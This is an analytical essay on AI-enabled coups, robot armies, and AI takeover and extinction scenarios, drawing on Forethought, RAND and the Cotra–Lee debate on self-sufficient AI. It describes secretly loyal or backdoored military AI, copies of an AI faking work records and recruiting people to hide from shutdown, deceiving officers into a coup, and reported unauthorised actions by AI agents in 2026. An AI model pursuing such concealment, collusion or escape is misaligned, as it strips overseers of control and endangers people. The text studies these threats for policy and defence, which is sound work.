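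A small force can seize power, but only if no stronger force intervenes. Forethought cites coups by 60 soldiers in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and by ten in Ghana in 1981. Its other example is weaker evidence, because after 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, French troops put him back in office within days. Davidson told AXRP that a leader could seize power with 10% of an automated army secretly loyal to him, as long as the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

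Programming military robots to do nothing while politicians dispute who is in charge favours whoever moves first, even though it may look safe. If 1,000 robots in a capital obey a plotter and 9,000 wait for the courts to rule, the plotter has the only active army in the city.

The Moscow plotters could have taken the parliament on the first night if they had owned 500 robots that obeyed the defence minister and could push through a crowd, climb stairs and arrest people. Fewer people would probably have come to defend the building, since they could not have talked the robots into changing sides. By morning the rest of the army would have heard that the building had fallen.

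Today's armed ground robots couldn't do this, and the people who operate, repair and supply them can refuse, as the Alpha officers did. An operator far from the crowd may find it easier to obey, but a plotter still has to persuade him. Automation at headquarters would remove more of the people who might refuse than ground robots do, if software such as Maven lets 20 people do the work of 2,000.

A coup can fail even after its troops take the capital. In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch and the elected government fled, but a general strike and uncooperative civil servants brought the new regime down within five days. Forethought expects AI workers to make strikes ineffective too, but that would mean automating power stations, ports and offices as well as an army. Until then, a coup leader with loyal robots would still have to persuade or frighten enough people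 into keeping the country running.

### How one person could control a machine army

AI could give one person this much control in three ways, according to Forethought. Under singular loyalty, machines openly put one leader's orders first. Under secret loyalty, they appear to serve the state but follow someone else's hidden instructions. With exclusive access, a few people have AI that is far better at hacking, weapons design or strategy than anyone else's. These lead to four military routes to a coup:

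| Route | What the plotter needs | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Robots that openly obey one leader | A partly automated army, and the political power to decide whom it obeys | Legislators, courts or officials block the robots before they enter service |
| Robots with a secret loyalty | AI that can hide a loyalty in other AI systems, and an army that buys them | A tester finds the loyalty, perhaps years later |
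| Hacking the army's robots | Much better hacking tools than the defenders have | The robots run different software, or an off-switch still works |
| Building a private robot army | AI that designs weapons, and automated factories | Someone notices the factories, or the regular army fights back |

A leader would not need a clever plan to seize power if military robots were openly built to obey him. Davidson imagines a US president who insists, during a confrontation with China, that military robots must obey the commander-in-chief, as drones always have. Critics warn of a coup, but the president has enough support to overrule them. He then begins to ignore the courts and Congress. When mass protests break out, he orders the robots to clear the streets, probably without much killing, because he wants to look legitimate. Davidson isn't confident that the Constitution's wording would forbid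 such an army, though he thinks the army would clearly violate its purpose. Congress would have to fund the robots, and many officials and engineers would have to approve and build them, so opponents would have their best chance of stopping them before they entered service.

Building secret loyalty into AI systems suits the head of a leading AI company better than a president. In Forethought's scenario, he replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey him, then orders these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next, and eventually the armed forces buy robots that these systems designed. Researchers have already trained language models that behave normally until a particular cue appears, but Forethought says the deception developers can train into models today is basic and easy to discover.

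On the podcast AXRP, Davidson described several obstacles to building a hidden loyalty into military AI. Someone could expose the loyalty years later by running a better test on a stored copy of the model. The company's main model would probably not control weapons directly. An army would have hundreds of specialised systems, and the plotter would have to put the hidden loyalty into enough of them without being caught by military reviewers, who are already looking for Chinese sabotage.

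Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, argued that a company that can make an AI system hide its loyalty should worry that the system is also hiding aims of its own, in which case the coup would put the AI in charge. Davidson replied that the company could train the system to pass outsiders' tests while keeping its own, better tests out of the training. But he agreed that the worry might stop a plotter from rushing the system into military use. A plotter who wrongly trusted his AI could still carry out the coup and later lose power to it.

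Arms companies already make weapons that could overthrow a government, but Davidson knew of none that had tried to use them that way. He pointed to two protections, that soldiers operate the weapons and that several competing companies supply them. Autonomous weapons would not need soldiers to operate them, and competition would end if one AI company got so far ahead that its systems designed everyone's weapons. Hacking would also become easier, because thousands of machines might share the same flaw.

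A private robot army is the only one of the four routes that doesn't require the state to automate its forces first. It is also the most speculative, because the plotter's factories would have to produce weapons good enough to beat or deter a regular army before anyone reacted. But the plotter wouldn't need as many drones as Ukraine uses if a few thousand could win in one night.

Davidson told Filan that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was 10%, a number he called "very made up". His rough reasoning had two uncertain steps at about 40% each, which gives 16%. He said the estimate should perhaps be higher because either a president or a company could attempt a coup. He considers countries such as China and Russia more vulnerable because their leaders already face few checks.

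### AI systems that act for themselves

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI systems could defeat humanity even if each were no cleverer than a person. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he sets aside the question of why they would try and asks only whether they could win if they worked together:

1. Training an AI system takes far more computing than running one copy of it.
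2. The developer of the first human-level system could therefore use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.
3. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.
4. They could then secure places where nobody can shut them down.
5. From there they could build enough weapons, or disable enough of everyone else's, to overpower human armies.

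Round numbers show how the second step works. If training takes 10³⁰ calculations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ a second, a copy uses about 3.2 × 10²¹ in a year:

10³⁰ ÷ (3.2 × 10²¹) ≈ 300 million copies

The number of copies depends on how much computing each one needs. Newer models often use much more computing per problem than older ones. If each copy needed 100 times as much, the same computers would run 3 million copies, which is closer to the size of a large army than to that of a large nation.

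People could switch off the computers that run the AIs. Karnofsky accepts that an attack on the main data centres would greatly reduce the number of AIs, so he expects the AIs to behave well until they have somewhere safe to go. They might fake their work records on a company's servers. They might also recruit people to rent buildings and equipment for them, and such a building would look like any other business to the authorities.

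Computing power and electricity limit how many copies could hide this way. One current AI chip draws about a kilowatt and does roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, enough to run ten of Karnofsky's copies. A million copies would need 100,000 chips and at least 100 megawatts, as much as a small city uses. A site that large is hard to disguise, and a government could cut its power in minutes. Ten thousand copies would need only about one megawatt, which wouldn't stand out, but they would be a much weaker opponent.

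Cutting the power also requires people to know which sites are involved and to agree that the danger justifies it. Hospitals, banks and the army might depend on the same data centres. AIs that had already taken over armed drones could defend their power supply, at least until the drones needed parts and repairs. In the early stages of a takeover, machines would need human labour almost everywhere.

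Karnofsky's calculation does not show that AI systems would unite. If systems from different companies didn't cooperate, people would have millions of AI helpers too. He answers that a balance of power among companies and governments is no protection once the AIs share goals that people don't. That is true, but whether they would share such goals is the point in dispute. In 2026 AI agents took unauthorised actions several times, sometimes in large coordinated groups. These incidents make the premise less far-fetched, although none involved weapons.

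The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that a lack of robots would hardly hold an AI system back. He points out that Hitler and Stalin were not especially strong, but gained power by using words to get millions of people to fight for them. An AI system could likewise persuade people, pay them with stolen money or blackmail them, all of which human criminals already do over the internet. In an interview summarised in Metacast's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord also discusses the dangers of autonomous military systems and power grabs led by people.

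Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe one such scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* ("omnicidal" means killing all or almost all humans). An AI system at a social media company has a robot deliver a bag of cash to an employee of a more advanced AI company. The employee, bribed and a little frightened, hands over a copy of that company's AI. The two systems then announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. More than a few per cent of humanity, but less than half, side with them and help them win a global war.

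The employee could end the plot by calling the police. An AI system that relies on people has the same problem as the Moscow plotters, since its helpers may refuse once they understand the plan. It could split the work so that no helper saw the whole plan, as criminal gangs do. That would be enough to get people to move money or rent a warehouse, but people told to storm a parliament would understand what they were being asked to do.

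There is also little evidence that AI could persuade people to commit treason. Davidson told AXRP that, as he remembered it, AI posts in a University of Zurich experiment on a Reddit debating forum were more persuasive than nearly all the human ones. But changing a stranger's opinion online is much easier than persuading a colonel to turn against his government.

An AI system might do better by deceiving officers into joining a coup. Forethought warns that a person who had hacked into military communications could make a coup's success look inevitable, and that a person who controlled an AI adviser used by many officers could have it tell all of them at once to join. An AI system could use either method on its own behalf. Each officer might obey because he believed the others had already agreed. The deception would fail if enough officers met in person and found out that none of them had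 agreed.

### Automated red lines

Critch and Tsimerman also describe a war that grows far beyond what its leaders planned. They class it as intentional killing by states because governments program the machines to attack, even though nobody in the story sets out to kill almost everyone.

In one scenario, automation makes countries less dependent on trade, so each has less to lose from a war. Armies then station millions of drones along their borders and put AI systems in command, since no human staff can direct so many at once. Political leaders write red lines into the software, partly to look tough in negotiations. When one side crosses a line, the other side's drones attack automatically, which crosses one of the first side's lines. The fighting spreads faster than leaders can agree to stop it, and backing down would make them look weak to their voters.

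Whether such an incident grows or fades depends on how strongly each side responds. Suppose ten drones stray over a border, and the two sides then take turns responding, with one response every five minutes. If each response uses 1.5 times as many drones as the one before, the twelfth response, after an hour, uses about 1,300 drones, and the 24th, after two hours, uses almost 170,000. If each response is instead 0.8 times the size of the last, the exchange fades out within the hour. The fighting keeps growing when both sides respond with 1.5 times the force used against them, even though each government may see its own response as ordinary deterrence.

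In practice, supply and range would limit the exchange. A single response of 170,000 drones would equal most of Ukraine's monthly use at the lowest estimate, and people would have to charge, arm and position them all beforehand. Small drones also can't fly far beyond the border. The exchange could kill thousands of people and then stop, unless the red lines also covered missiles or leaders responded to the losses by using them. To reach the global war in the story, the armies would need automated factories and supply lines as well as automated weapons.

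Stock markets have had a milder version of this problem. On 6 May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped push US share prices down by about 9%, much of it within minutes. A five-second halt in one futures market stopped the fall. An exchange can impose a pause because everyone trades through it. Two hostile armies would have to agree on a pause in advance, and each would fear that the other would keep attacking during it. Letting a language model decide when to pause wouldn't obviously help, since such models have escalated in simulated crises, especially under deadlines.

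### Slow adoption, divided control and loyalty tests

Generals have their own reasons to be cautious about robots, which a supplier, a rival officer or a foreign hacker could turn against them. Slow adoption gives them time to find faults, and most of these scenarios can't happen until a force has automated much of its fighting. But generals may become less cautious in a war. Ukraine rapidly expanded its use of ground robots because it was short of soldiers, and the Pentagon can waive its review of autonomous weapons for urgent military needs.

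To keep any one person from controlling a whole machine army, Forethought suggests giving each officer only a small group of autonomous weapons. A general who wanted to use many of them would then have to go through human subordinates, who could refuse. Alternatively, large operations could require approval from several people, and a court might be able to veto them. Either rule would also slow an escalating exchange at the border, but commanders would want to remove that delay if they thought the enemy's machines would strike first.

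The report also recommends a remote off-switch that people control and that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment. This would be valuable against a machine rebellion. In a coup, though, a leader who held the switch could turn off every robot that might oppose him and leave his own running, so control of the switch would have to be divided too. An enemy would also try hard to find a way to trigger it.

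Testing for secret loyalties is easier when an army has several suppliers. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that one company's AI could drive a robot while another company's could shut it down. If each system had a 10% chance of having a secret loyalty, and the two risks were independent, there would be a 1% chance that both did. That chance could be close to 10% if both companies had used the same AI to write their software. An army under pressure would be tempted to buy everything from the company with the best AI, which might also be the only one able to test its own product properly.

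Robots could also be better than soldiers at refusing illegal orders. Forethought wants developers to train military AI to follow the law and reject such orders, whoever gives them. Such an army wouldn't give in to threats or join the side that seemed to be winning. Filan worries that it could be too obedient to the law, noting that the American colonies broke away from Britain illegally. Davidson conceded that even a careful version might lock in too much.

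What the law requires can also be unclear during a coup. The Moscow plotters announced that Gorbachev was too ill to govern and that his vice-president had lawfully taken over. A robot outside the parliament that was programmed to obey the law would have had to detect this lie. If it had treated official announcements as true, it would have helped the coup.

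## Extinction scenarios and machines' dependence on human labour

An AI system that seized control could keep people alive to run its power stations and repair its machines. If it killed everyone, it would have to do that work itself or stop running. AI therefore could not outlast humanity until machines can manage without human labour, and informed estimates of when that could happen differ by decades.

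### RAND's three cases

In May 2025 Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, a US research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer writes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, in Scientific American, that they examined whether an AI could cause human extinction and set aside whether it would try. They did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors as extinction.

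| Case | What the team concluded |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Even all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and too spread out |
| Pathogens | Extinction is possible, but the attacker would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off |
| Climate | Ordinary warming would not kill everyone, but deliberate release of much stronger greenhouse gases could |

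A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. He also thinks none of these extinctions could happen by accident.

The climate case came closest to disproving the hypothesis. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling it "a true extinction threat" but describing AI's part in it as unclear. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to disprove, since a plan could have a good chance of working without being certain to. The study is decent evidence that killing everyone is hard, but it doesn't give a probability, and the three people who conducted it examined only three methods and could have missed others.

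The team concluded that an AI would need four things:

1. The aim of causing extinction.
2. Control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to get people to help it and to hide what it was doing.
4. The ability to keep going without people, because it would still have to deal with survivors after society had collapsed.

According to Vermeer, an AI that lacked even one of these would fail, but he thinks someone could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgment that today's AI can't cause humanity to lose control. It would first have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown.

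In the three cases, robots only replace the people who would otherwise help the AI or maintain its equipment. None of the cases depends on a robot army, which would struggle, as the warheads would, to reach scattered survivors.

In a separate paper a few months later, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of civilian robots, including driverless cars and drones, could be "a software update away" from serving an attacker. Their worst case is a state, or an AI with its own aims, using hijacked machines to wage war inside the United States. They don't cover robot armies that an enemy state builds for itself, and they don't claim that hijacked robots could cause extinction. But they warn that a country that had come to depend on robots for most repair work might have too few trained people to restore its power and transport after such an attack.

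### The rebuttal

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied to RAND's extinction study within weeks in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that RAND had no reason to expect an AI much cleverer than people to stick to three methods people had already thought of. Its main objection is that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In May 1940 German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and a country of 9 million surrendered after losing roughly one in every 7,800 inhabitants to the bombing. An AI that took control this way could then kill the rest by any means and at any pace.

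One reader objected that the reply described no concrete method of its own and had changed the subject from killing everyone to taking power. The first objection is fair, but the second is weaker, because seizing power could make extinction easier. The survivors in RAND's scenarios are free to isolate themselves, move and rebuild, but people might not have that freedom if their ruler controlled the food and the roads.

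The Rotterdam comparison still doesn't fully support the Observatory's argument. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already deep inside their country, and most of them expected to live. Germany then relied on Dutch officials to run the country, and lost control of it five years later. An AI in the same position would need human police, engineers and electricians until its machines could do their jobs, and those workers could refuse.

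In the comments, the Observatory argues that an AI would be in no hurry, since humans who lost control would probably never regain it and the AI would have billions of years. This rebuttal removes the need to kill everyone quickly, but it still depends on RAND's fourth requirement, because it requires the AI to keep itself running without people who might rebel.

### Self-sufficient AI

RAND's version of that requirement could be fairly modest. An AI might run for a few years on solar panels and a warehouse of spare parts while it hunted the last survivors, then break down permanently. An AI whose goal was to keep operating long after humans were gone would need far more.

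Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Self-sufficient AI*, published in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) proposes a milestone that she hopes people will find harder to argue about than "artificial general intelligence". She defines a self-sufficient AI population as one with enough chips, power plants, factories and robots to keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

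Just to stay switched on, machines would have to repair and eventually replace power lines, cooling systems and buildings. To grow, they would also have to mine pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and find buildings and electricity for the chips. Over longer periods they would need substitutes for materials that ran out and protection against geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

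An AI that could run a power station might still lose its electricity if a company employed people to run the station and they suddenly died. Cotra therefore considers it an advantage that her definition tests whether companies have actually handed the work over to AI, rather than only whether AI could do it. She expects companies to do so within a couple of years of the technology being good enough, since automation would let them grow faster and more cheaply.

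A later issue of Planned Obsolescence divides the shift from human to machine labour into stages. Cotra calls the point when machines could first produce anything by themselves "adequacy". Farming has not reached it, because without human work tractors would stand idle and output would fall by 100%. "Parity" comes when losing the machines would slow the work more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed it up. Self-sufficient AI requires roughly the first stage, adequacy, in everything that goes into making and powering AI. Cotra thinks that by the time machines reached supremacy in that work, every country would rely on an entirely automated military and AI systems could easily take over the world.

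### Ten years or fifty

Cotra debated the timing with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026). She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and in her essay she also thought it might come within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

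Cotra's forecast assumes that companies will automate physical work and software at the same time, and that AI will become much more intelligent. In her later essay, AI first takes over AI research, and the resulting systems learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Whether research would speed up that much is uncertain. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains that the process reinforces itself if doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. Estimates from past research suggest a good chance that it does, but they don't rule out a smaller effect.

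Lee has spent years reporting on robots and thinks that projects in the physical world nearly always take longer than people expect. Six years earlier, he saw small wheeled robots from Starship delivering lunches at a university. They worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but that still hasn't happened. Waymo's driverless taxis handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix. Even after someone builds a robot with all the physical abilities of a person, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable ones.

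Lee's examples are good evidence that a working prototype shouldn't be counted as a finished product, but they are less useful for judging how fast a very profitable machine would spread. Lunch delivery has thin margins, as he admits, while a robot that could help make AI chips might pay for itself quickly.

### Brains or bodies

Much of the disagreement is about why today's humanoid robots aren't more useful. Cotra suspects the problem is their software. Factories already make the robots by the thousand, so if better AI could control the existing bodies, it would have a workforce right away. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially their hands and batteries.

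Both make concessions. Cotra asks whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, the shortage of good hands would be due to a lack of money rather than knowledge. Lee thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. That would help in a new factory, but it would do little to keep the power on until someone replaced millions of old valves, pylons and cable ducts.

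### Robots that break every week

Lee also worries about the durability of robot bodies. A person heals after a cut and can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory.

Suppose each robot works 100 hours a week and breaks down once a week. If another robot needs 20 hours to repair it, the fleet spends a fifth of its working time on repairs, which is wasteful but sustainable. If each repair takes 100 hours, including the work of making the parts, the fleet can do nothing except repair itself. To survive without human mechanics, a robot population has to keep its repair time well below that level.

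Manufacturers also treat durability as a separate problem from production. AgiBot, the Chinese company that ships the most humanoids, told Global Times (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026) that building a prototype, designing for mass production and setting up long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges". AgiBot claimed to have met all three, but figures for how long its robots last between repairs would be better evidence of durability than the 20,000 it has built.

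Lee also thinks most factories will have little reason to buy humanoids. A simpler machine bolted to the floor can often do 90% of a task, with a person carrying parts to it, and this combination costs less than a humanoid. Companies could therefore automate almost everything and still need somebody in the building. This weakens Cotra's argument from profit, because automating the last 1% of the work may cost more than it saves.

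### What the textbooks leave out

Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which setting stops a particular machine from producing faults, and much of this knowledge isn't written down.

Cotra replied that companies will train AI on what those workers do because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, added that a shortage of trained people already makes it hard to build chip plants in the United States. Lee accepted that more plants would be profitable, but wasn't sure that replacing workers would make an existing plant run much faster.

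His thought experiment is harsher than Cotra's forecast, in which workers would still be there to teach the machines. But the machines would have to learn every essential job, including those at obscure suppliers where automation isn't very profitable. If there were 1,000 essential jobs and a 99.9% chance that AI had learned each one (both invented figures), the chance that it had learned them all would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Missing one job wouldn't necessarily be fatal, because a few years' stock of the part it produced might give AI time to work out how to make more.

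When Collier asked about these suppliers, Cotra pointed to general-purpose robots. She expects physical work to be automated in the same way as mental work, where engineers first automated narrow tasks such as chess and later trained single systems to write code, hold conversations and answer questions. If she is right, nobody will have to design a separate machine for each obscure job.

### How many people AI still needs

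Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people, though nobody seems to have counted them. She would like researchers to map the whole supply chain, from mines to power stations, and track how many people it could lose and still keep running.

Cotra also considers a halfway stage in which an AI directs unskilled people through cameras and earpieces, so it needs their physical labour but not their expertise. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra asked whether millions of robots and only thousands of people could sustain such a society. Lee said no and first suggested that tens of millions of people would be needed, then said he didn't know whether the number was in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

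His reason is that the work is geographically scattered, with one person needed at a mine in Chile and another up a telephone pole on another continent. If machines did 99% of the work at a mine with 200 workers, the work of two people would be left. But keeping even one person on site at all hours takes at least five people on 40-hour weeks, because a week has 168 hours. Across thousands of scattered sites, the number of people needed falls much more slowly than the amount of work.

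The number of human workers an AI needs affects how a takeover might go. An AI that needs 10 million willing workers is vulnerable to a strike. Once it needs only a few thousand, Cotra points out, it could rely on people it had coerced or who had chosen its side. She also thinks AI systems could take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for physical work. That dependence would then protect humanity from extinction but not from losing its freedom, and only until machines could do the work themselves.

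### Routes without robots

AI may also be able to become self-sufficient without robots. Cotra can imagine very advanced AI directing laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Bacteria can reproduce within hours using common elements, but that doesn't establish whether anyone could engineer a version that would run an AI, or how long it would take.

Lee draws the opposite lesson from biology, that the human body might be hard to match with steel and plastic. People build aircraft that outperform birds in some ways, but nobody can build a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Lee accepts that enough clever AI would probably find some other technology, though he thinks it could take decades to develop.

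Cotra finds it hard to give this route a very low probability, and part of her shorter forecast depends on it. That part is also the hardest to check, because a laboratory breakthrough might give little warning, whereas robot production can be tracked through factories and sales figures.

### Humanoid production in 2026

Analysts disagree about how many humanoid robots companies ship, partly because they define the robots differently. For 2025, the research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 (Fortune, 2026), while Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 installations (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*). Shipments have grown fast since then. Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000 in the first half of 2026 and expects more than 50,000 for the year (*Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*, 2026). A rival firm counted 19,100 in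 the same half-year and expects about 60,000 for the year (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026).

Companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total above 38,000, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Much of the increase came from robots that greet and guide visitors. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 in one Chinese theme park company's parks by the end of the year. In factories and warehouses, companies were mostly still testing whether the robots could do the work.

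Counterpoint says over 60% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of the year went into entertainment, research and producing training data, with 13% in manufacturing and 5% in warehouses. WAM's source says industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70%. Both could be right if WAM's source counts rented dancing robots as commercial. In either case, very few of these robots do the mining, wiring and repair that a self-sufficient AI would depend on.

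### From thousands to 100 million a year

Lee's figure of 100 million robots gives a sense of the scale required. Raising output from 10,000 robots a year to 100 million a year is a 10,000-fold increase. That takes a little over 13 doublings, or about 13 years at one doubling a year and under seven at two.

Production has already passed 10,000. Growing from 50,000 in 2026 to 100 million takes 11 doublings. The table projects production at several growth rates until it reaches 100 million. The last two rows start from the analysts' own forecasts, but neither firm's forecast reaches 100 million.

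| Growth in yearly output | Doublings per year | Year output reaches 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Two doublings a year | 2 | 2032 |
| Counterpoint's expected growth for 2026 (210%) | 1.6 | 2033 |
| One doubling a year | 1 | 2037 |
| IDC's forecast to 2030, extended | almost 1 | 2038 |
| Omdia's forecast to 2035, extended | 0.8 | 2042 |

IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030. Omdia forecasts nearly 2.6 million a year by 2035, according to Gizmochina (2026). If output doubled every year, it would reach about 26 million in 2035, ten times Omdia's figure, and factories would have built a total of about 100 million robots by the end of 2036. If 100 million robots are enough, Cotra's ten-year forecast is therefore compatible with annual doubling, but that is much faster growth than Omdia expects.

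Her scenario may need fewer robots, since in the debate she spoke of millions of bodies for an AI civilisation of reasonable size. If the number of robots doubles every year, needing a hundred times as many delays the date by less than seven years. Whether the robots can do the work without people matters more than whether 1 million or 100 million are needed.

Several things could break the trend. Buyers may run out first. At 1,000 robots per theme park company, 100 million robots would need 100,000 such companies, so growth soon depends on robots being profitable in ordinary work. Parts could also run short. Building 100 million humanoids a year with 20 motors each would take 2 billion motors, most of them with precise gears. Batteries look less difficult, since 100 million packs of 2.3 kWh come to 230 gigawatt-hours, less than a quarter of current annual world production. Trade barriers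 could also limit growth, because Chinese companies ship more than 97% of humanoids and other governments may block imports.

While output is doubling each year, short robot lifespans delay the fleet's growth only a little, because most of the robots are new. If every robot lasted only a year, the working fleet in 2036 would be about 50 million instead of 100 million, a delay of one year. Short lifespans become a bigger problem when growth stops, because all the factories' output then goes to replacing robots that wear out.

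### Factories that build factories

Past some point, robots could speed up their own production. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* describes three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots replace the workers, and finally very small machines take over manufacturing.

The first stage alone might raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. *The industrial explosion* multiplies three rough guesses: workers twice as productive, organisations three times as well run, and twice as many people in manual jobs. The result is 12, which the essay rounds down to ten. This is a guess about a world where AI is far more powerful and needs more manual workers than before.

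Forethought estimates that in the second stage, robots and their factories could double in number about once a year using current physical technology. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar figure using standard US input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from the others. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, describes using these tables to work out how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free.

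These estimates cover the entire production chain. If 1,000 robots assemble another 1,000 in a year, the number of robots doubles, but the capacity of the mines, steelworks and power stations that supply them does not. Humanoid makers can triple their output for now because they use a tiny share of the world's motors and metal. Once robots needed a large share of these supplies, their production could grow only as fast as the rest of industry, for which doubling every year would be extraordinarily fast.

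Binder's calculation also assumes something that Cotra and Lee dispute. It treats labour as free throughout the economy, which means that machines already do all the work, including the last 1% that Lee expects to stay with people. If Lee is right about that 1%, growth would slow to the pace at which people could be trained and moved to where they were needed. The calculation shows that self-sufficient machines could multiply quickly, but it does not show when they will exist.

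### The robot economy in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a much faster build-up. In the story, AI systems far more capable than people appear around the end of 2027. Governments set up special economic zones for them, companies convert car plants, and about a year later the factories are making roughly a million robots a month.

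Manufacturers shipped about 5,300 humanoid robots a month in the third quarter of 2026. Shipments would have to double about seven and a half times to reach a million a month. To get there by the end of 2028, they would have to double about every three and a half months, more than twice as fast as in 2026. At one doubling a year, it would take until 2034. IDC's forecast for 2030 is equivalent to about 43,000 a month.

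The scenario, whose dates have since been revised, assumes that superhuman AI would design the robots and plan the factories, and that enormous investment would pay for them. It does not extend a sales trend. The car industry has the capacity, since it builds around 90 million vehicles a year and a million humanoids would weigh less than 50,000 cars. Retooling its factories would be the slower part. In the Second World War, Ford took about three years from breaking ground at its Willow Run plant to producing a bomber every hour, even though the US government was paying and the bomber had already flown. Very capable AI might cut the planning to weeks, but it would still have to wait for machine tools, and for the first robots to wear out so that it could find their faults.

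In the darker of the scenario's two endings, people who think the AI is working for them help it build a robot economy. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with pathogens and uses drones to kill survivors. The robots, produced at a rate of a million a month, contribute little to the killing, but they let the AI keep its power stations running afterwards.

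## Forecasts and how earlier ones turned out

In 2000 the US Congress set a goal in law that a third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles would be unmanned by 2015. In 2015 the US Army had thousands of small bomb-disposal robots but no unmanned combat vehicles in regular service. Generals and governments have since given a similar figure several times, usually for a date about ten or fifteen years away.

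AI forecasters often give earlier dates, but for software rather than armies. A forecast that AI will write all of a company's code in 2028 is compatible with a general's forecast that a third of his army will be robots in 2039.

### A quarter to a third of the army

Russia's deadline for a similar goal was 2025. The Dragon's Tales blog post *Russia Aims to Have 30% of its Combat Power to be Robotic* (2016) describes a plan for remotely controlled and robotic machines to make up about 30% of Russia's combat power within ten years. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a briefing for US legislators, gives the target as 30% of military equipment. The original wording is hard to check because Russia's 2014 robotics programme is a classified document, according to the analyst Samuel Bendett in a CNAS (2020) discussion.

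Whether the forecast came true depends on which of the two wordings is used. Unmanned systems now conduct up to 80% of Russia's fire missions, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. If that is a fair measure of combat power, Russia easily passed 30%, mostly with small aerial drones that people fly. RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition* notes that Russia's first armed drone entered service only in late 2020, so nearly all of this growth came in the last few years, under the pressure of war.

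The robots Russia had planned for land warfare failed. The Uran-9, unveiled in 2016, carried a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026), in trials in Syria its operators could control it from only 300 to 500 metres away in built-up areas, and they sometimes lost contact for up to an hour and a half. Another robot, the Nerekhta, reportedly outperformed crewed vehicles in a test around 2017. Both have dropped out of sight since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

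After the Syrian trials, Russian specialists concluded that such robots would not be able to carry out combat missions for another 10 to 15 years. That forecast may prove right for a machine as complicated as the Uran-9, but it was too pessimistic about simpler ones. In 2024 Russia began mass-producing the Kurier, a small tracked robot built by volunteers in the Siberian city of Ulan-Ude. Some Kuriers carry machine guns or grenade launchers.

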